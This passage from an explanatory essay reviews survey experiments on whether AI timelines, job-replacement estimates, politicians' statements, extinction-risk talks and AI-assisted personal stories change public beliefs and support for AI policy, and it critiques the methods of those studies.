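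The dates may also have been unsurprising. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that American adults surveyed in 2023 expected the first artificial general intelligence in two years and the first human-level AI in five. Someone who already held those views would learn little from a forecast of 2026 or 2030. But respondents also expected superintelligence as soon as human-level AI, which suggests that many had no firm idea of what the terms meant. People could also expect human-level AI by 2028 without expecting to lose their jobs by then.

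The choice of policies matters too, since someone alarmed by the pace of AI might prefer compulsory safety tests or a slower release of new models. Still, the result fits earlier research. A 2022 paper by Zhang was subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences", and Menon and Zhang note that making other risks feel closer often fails to increase support for policies against them. Their experiment is good evidence that telling people an early date does little, but much weaker evidence about people who come to believe the date.

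### A share of jobs instead of a date

In another experiment, people's beliefs did change, though only slightly. *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, studied full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. They first estimated the share of jobs that generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years, and the median answers were 10%, 20% and 30%. Some then read that a well-known study put the share at 14%, while others read that it was 47%. Everyone then answered the questions again.

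The researchers analysed the answers of 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese employees. They compared how much each person's estimate changed with the gap between the figure that person had read and their earlier estimate. For every point in that gap, estimates moved by between 0.02 and 0.11 points. These fractions come from the paper's table of results, as its main text puts the changes about a hundred times too high. The two figures were 33 points apart, which implies that reading 47% instead of 14% moved estimates by about 0.7 to 3.6 points.

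| How far ahead people were forecasting | Extra share of jobs expected to go, United States | Extra share of jobs expected to go, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 years | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 years | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |

Even for the ten-year forecast, 46% of Americans and 59% of Japanese employees did not change their answer. For the one-year forecast, about a fifth of Americans moved their answer away from the figure they had read. On the ten-year question, Americans who weren't confident in their first answer changed it by about three times as much as those who were.

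Employees may have revised their ten-year forecasts most because they felt least sure of them. The text also gave no date, so they may have assumed that the figure described the distant future. The text was partly misleading too, because the underlying studies estimated how many jobs were "exposed" to automation, and the researchers changed the word to "replaced" because they thought people would find "exposed" ambiguous. The 47% figure came from a 2017 study of computerisation, published several years before ChatGPT.

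Aoki and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to learn about generative AI and use it at work, but didn't ask about government policy. In Japan, 75% of those who read the higher figure were motivated to use it, compared with 70% of those who read the lower one. In the United States, the share was 63% in both groups. There was no clear effect on willingness to learn in either country.

The paper also estimates that, in Japan, each extra point in the share of jobs people expected to be lost within a year raised their willingness to use AI by 4.9 points. This is mostly the same five-point gap divided by a change in belief of about one point. It assumes that the 47% figure affected willingness only by changing this belief. If reading the figure also made AI sound important, the effect of the belief itself would be smaller.

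Still, the Japanese employees showed a kind of urgency. They seem to have responded to a larger threat by wanting to keep up with the technology, which wouldn't put pressure on legislators. Americans who came to expect more job replacement also expected less demand for their own work within a year, but they were no more eager to use AI.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why only one clearly moved beliefs.

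| | Menon and Zhang | Aoki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people read | A year in which job-threatening AI would arrive | A share of jobs that AI could replace, with no year |
| Belief measured | When AI would automate their own and others' jobs | What share of jobs AI would replace within 1, 5 and 10 years |
| When people answered | After reading | Before and after reading |
| Urgency measured | Worry and support for policies | Willingness to learn about AI and use it at work |

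Asking the same person twice makes small changes easier to detect. Employees who read "47%" could also adjust their answer directly, because they were asked for a percentage of jobs. Marta would have to work out what a date means for her own job. She might accept that AI able to replace many professionals will arrive in 2026 and still expect to be selling plants in 2040. She would have to infer even more from a benchmark gain, which gives neither a date nor a number of jobs.

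Accurate information can also make people less worried. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) reports experiments with Americans and Germans, most of whom saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall. Giving some of them scientific information about automation's likely effects on work reduced their concern, although the response depended on their prior beliefs. A campaigner who shows careful evidence to a pessimistic audience could therefore calm it.

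### Speeches and petitions

Political arguments about AI have changed policy views more than forecast dates have. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. A control group read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and described both possibilities.

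In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it. The statements changed these shares by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
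| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The statements did affect demand for action, but they may not have done so by making people believe that AI is advancing fast. Each discussed AI's effects on the economy and ended with a promise of policies. Someone who read the pessimistic one learned that a politician wanted to protect workers, which is already an argument for intervention. People also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, which required more attention than most voters give a speech.

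The effect was less clear when people chose particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps reading anything about the subject made people think the government should act. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology.

Even fewer people were willing to act. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% did. The survey company allowed the link only at the end of the questionnaire, so some people probably lost interest or closed the page first. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read. Still, even when many people want politicians to act, very few may be willing to spend another minute asking them to.

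About two months later, between December 2024 and January 2025, 2,991 of the participants answered a follow-up survey. The groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or their support for any particular policy. Because the follow-up sample was about a quarter the size of the original, the researchers would have had trouble detecting a gap of less than seven points between the pessimistic group and the control group. But the differences across the four groups were so small (p = 0.80) that most of the original effect had probably disappeared.

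Much had happened before the follow-up, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. About 40% of follow-up participants had also read at least one article or blog post about automation or AI. Battiston and colleagues think the effects of their statements faded because the statements mostly reminded people of what they already thought, and they cite research in which new information had longer-lasting effects. By that reasoning, the effect of a surprising benchmark gain might last longer than that of a speech, but nobody appears to have tested this.

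### Managers who changed their plans

Managers can act on their beliefs about AI without waiting for a government. In November 2025, Merritt and colleagues showed American and British managers videos that had much larger effects than Menon and Zhang's forecasts. One two-minute video summarised research on which jobs AI could affect and its early effects on employment. Managers who watched it scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower on plans to adopt AI and willingness to argue for it than managers who watched a neutral video about AI companies. About two-thirds of those who saw the research video scored below the neutral group's average.

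The managers' concern didn't lead them to protect jobs. They lowered their hiring plans by 0.2 standard deviations and became no more willing to argue for hiring or against layoffs. Those who had expected to take on more staff reduced their plans to adopt AI the most. Merritt and colleagues think the video made managers want to keep things as they were.

Another video, on AI's productivity benefits, had no significant average effect. It is the closer comparison to a benchmark gain, since it was about AI's ability to do useful work. Over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, and about three-quarters reported that their teams used it at least weekly, so they probably learned little from the video. Among managers whose teams used AI less often, the video increased willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations.

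Only 13% of the managers had expected AI mainly to displace workers, so the video about jobs presented a view that most of them didn't already hold. Menon and Zhang's readers, by contrast, may already have believed the 2026 date. The managers' questions also followed closely from the video. After watching two minutes on how AI may displace workers, a manager could become more cautious about adopting it without having a view on what government should do. But the managers answered immediately, and their stated plans may not match what they later did at work.

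### Warnings of catastrophe

Campaigners who warn that AI could cause human extinction have also tested their messages. Their studies often report larger effects than the job experiments, partly because of how they measure change.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, showed news articles or videos about AI risk to 500 American and Dutch participants. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The rise was 4.8 points larger for videos than for articles.

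Every participant saw a message about AI risk, so there was no control group. Someone who estimates the risk of extinction, watches a video about it and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Psychologists call changes in answers caused by such guesses demand effects. If a third of the participants raised their estimates by 20 points to be agreeable, the average would rise by nearly seven points, which is how much it rose in this study.

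The study's other measure, which asked participants to rank events that might cause human extinction, had a further problem. An average of 40% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. The researchers counted everyone else as unaffected, including anyone who ranked it lower. If some people changed their rankings at random, those who moved AI up would count as successes, with nothing subtracted for those who moved it down.

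The Observatory didn't test how long the effects lasted, though it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. It found widespread support for government regulation among participants whose awareness had risen. Without knowing how many of them supported regulation beforehand, we can't tell whether the messages increased that support.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after surveys from 89 of them.

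Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, assuming that AI companies faced little outside interference. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The 15 people who knew little about the subject raised theirs by 12 points on average. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

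This study measured urgency by asking whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement had little room to rise because the participants had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement.

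Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to give higher estimates, even anonymously. Both researchers also took part in the event whose effect they measured. The comparison between newcomers and experts is uncertain because people reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, and an hour of unfamiliar arguments could have made some of them realise how little they had known. The study makes it plausible that a long discussion can influence newcomers who are already interested, but it provides little evidence about someone like Marta, who probably wouldn't have gone.

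Neither study measured how fast people thought AI was advancing. Someone who hears that advanced AI would be hard to control can raise their estimate of the risk of extinction without changing their view of when advanced AI will arrive.

### Dangers that feel close

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject to raise with most people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

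This method is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works, because respondents have to pick one as the most compelling even if none of the four would persuade them to contact their representative. The study didn't measure beliefs before and after people saw the messages, and the winning theme might not change anyone's behaviour.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found reason in their focus groups to doubt their best theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own work with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The Japanese employees who became keener to use AI seem to have reacted similarly. A message about jobs can therefore feel urgent to people who respond by retraining rather than by taking political action.

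A newer method makes distant dangers personal by having people write about them. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *The As-If Machine*) built an AI system that asks for details about a person's life, writes the start of a scenario and suggests phrases as the person continues the story. Participants in one experiment wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to grants for scientific training, and those in another wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives.

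The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read an expert-written story on the same general topic or to use the system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the advantage of writing a personal story over each alternative, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
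| How close the risk felt | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Participants felt the risk was closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but their policy views shifted far more in the one about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less divisive. They also measured policy views with two items in the first experiment and seven sliders in the second, covering the issue's importance, spending and willingness to oppose cuts. Better measurement could therefore explain some of the difference.

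These comparisons control for demand effects better than the before-and-after studies do. People who read the expert's story had also seen persuasive material on the topic and could guess what the researchers wanted, so a wish to please is less likely to explain the gap between the groups. It could still explain part of the gap, because writing a story for six minutes makes the study's purpose more obvious.

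Neither experiment concerned a danger from AI, but together they suggest one reason why Menon and Zhang's dates had so little effect. A forecast of 2026 makes a danger seem closer in time, but Marta may still think of it as happening to software engineers. A story about her own garden centre would make it seem closer to her life. Even then, as the experiment on science funding shows, she might not want a different policy.

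### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too quickly, but few seem to treat it as a leading political issue. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, written in May 2026, AI was not yet among the 20 issues Americans considered most important. It was the fastest-rising issue in a survey that January, so it may have moved up since May.

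Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in June 2025, when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

People can say they are concerned about AI and still consider it a low priority, because a question about AI alone doesn't require them to rank it against other issues. Suppose Marta rates the importance of her local hospital at nine out of ten, rent at eight and AI at four. A chart that raised AI to six would count as a large effect in most survey experiments, but she would still base her vote on the hospital. The experiments on job losses and political statements mainly measured views on AI and related policies, so they provide little evidence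 on whether a message can make people rank AI higher relative to other issues.

Events may do more than arguments about AI's pace to make people treat AI as urgent. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no interest in "AI regulation" in internet searches during years of prominent warnings, including open letters and an international summit. Searches rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that the reports prompted the rise, but some people may have been searching to learn about the news rather than because they supported new rules.

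Politicians have also done little to make AI a voting issue. Battiston and colleagues found that AI barely featured in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe and the United States. They think parties avoid the issue because nobody knows who the long-term winners and losers will be, and because arguments about AI tend to move people towards moderate positions instead of creating loyal supporters. They also warn that voters who want action on AI may lose interest in politics if no party offers it.
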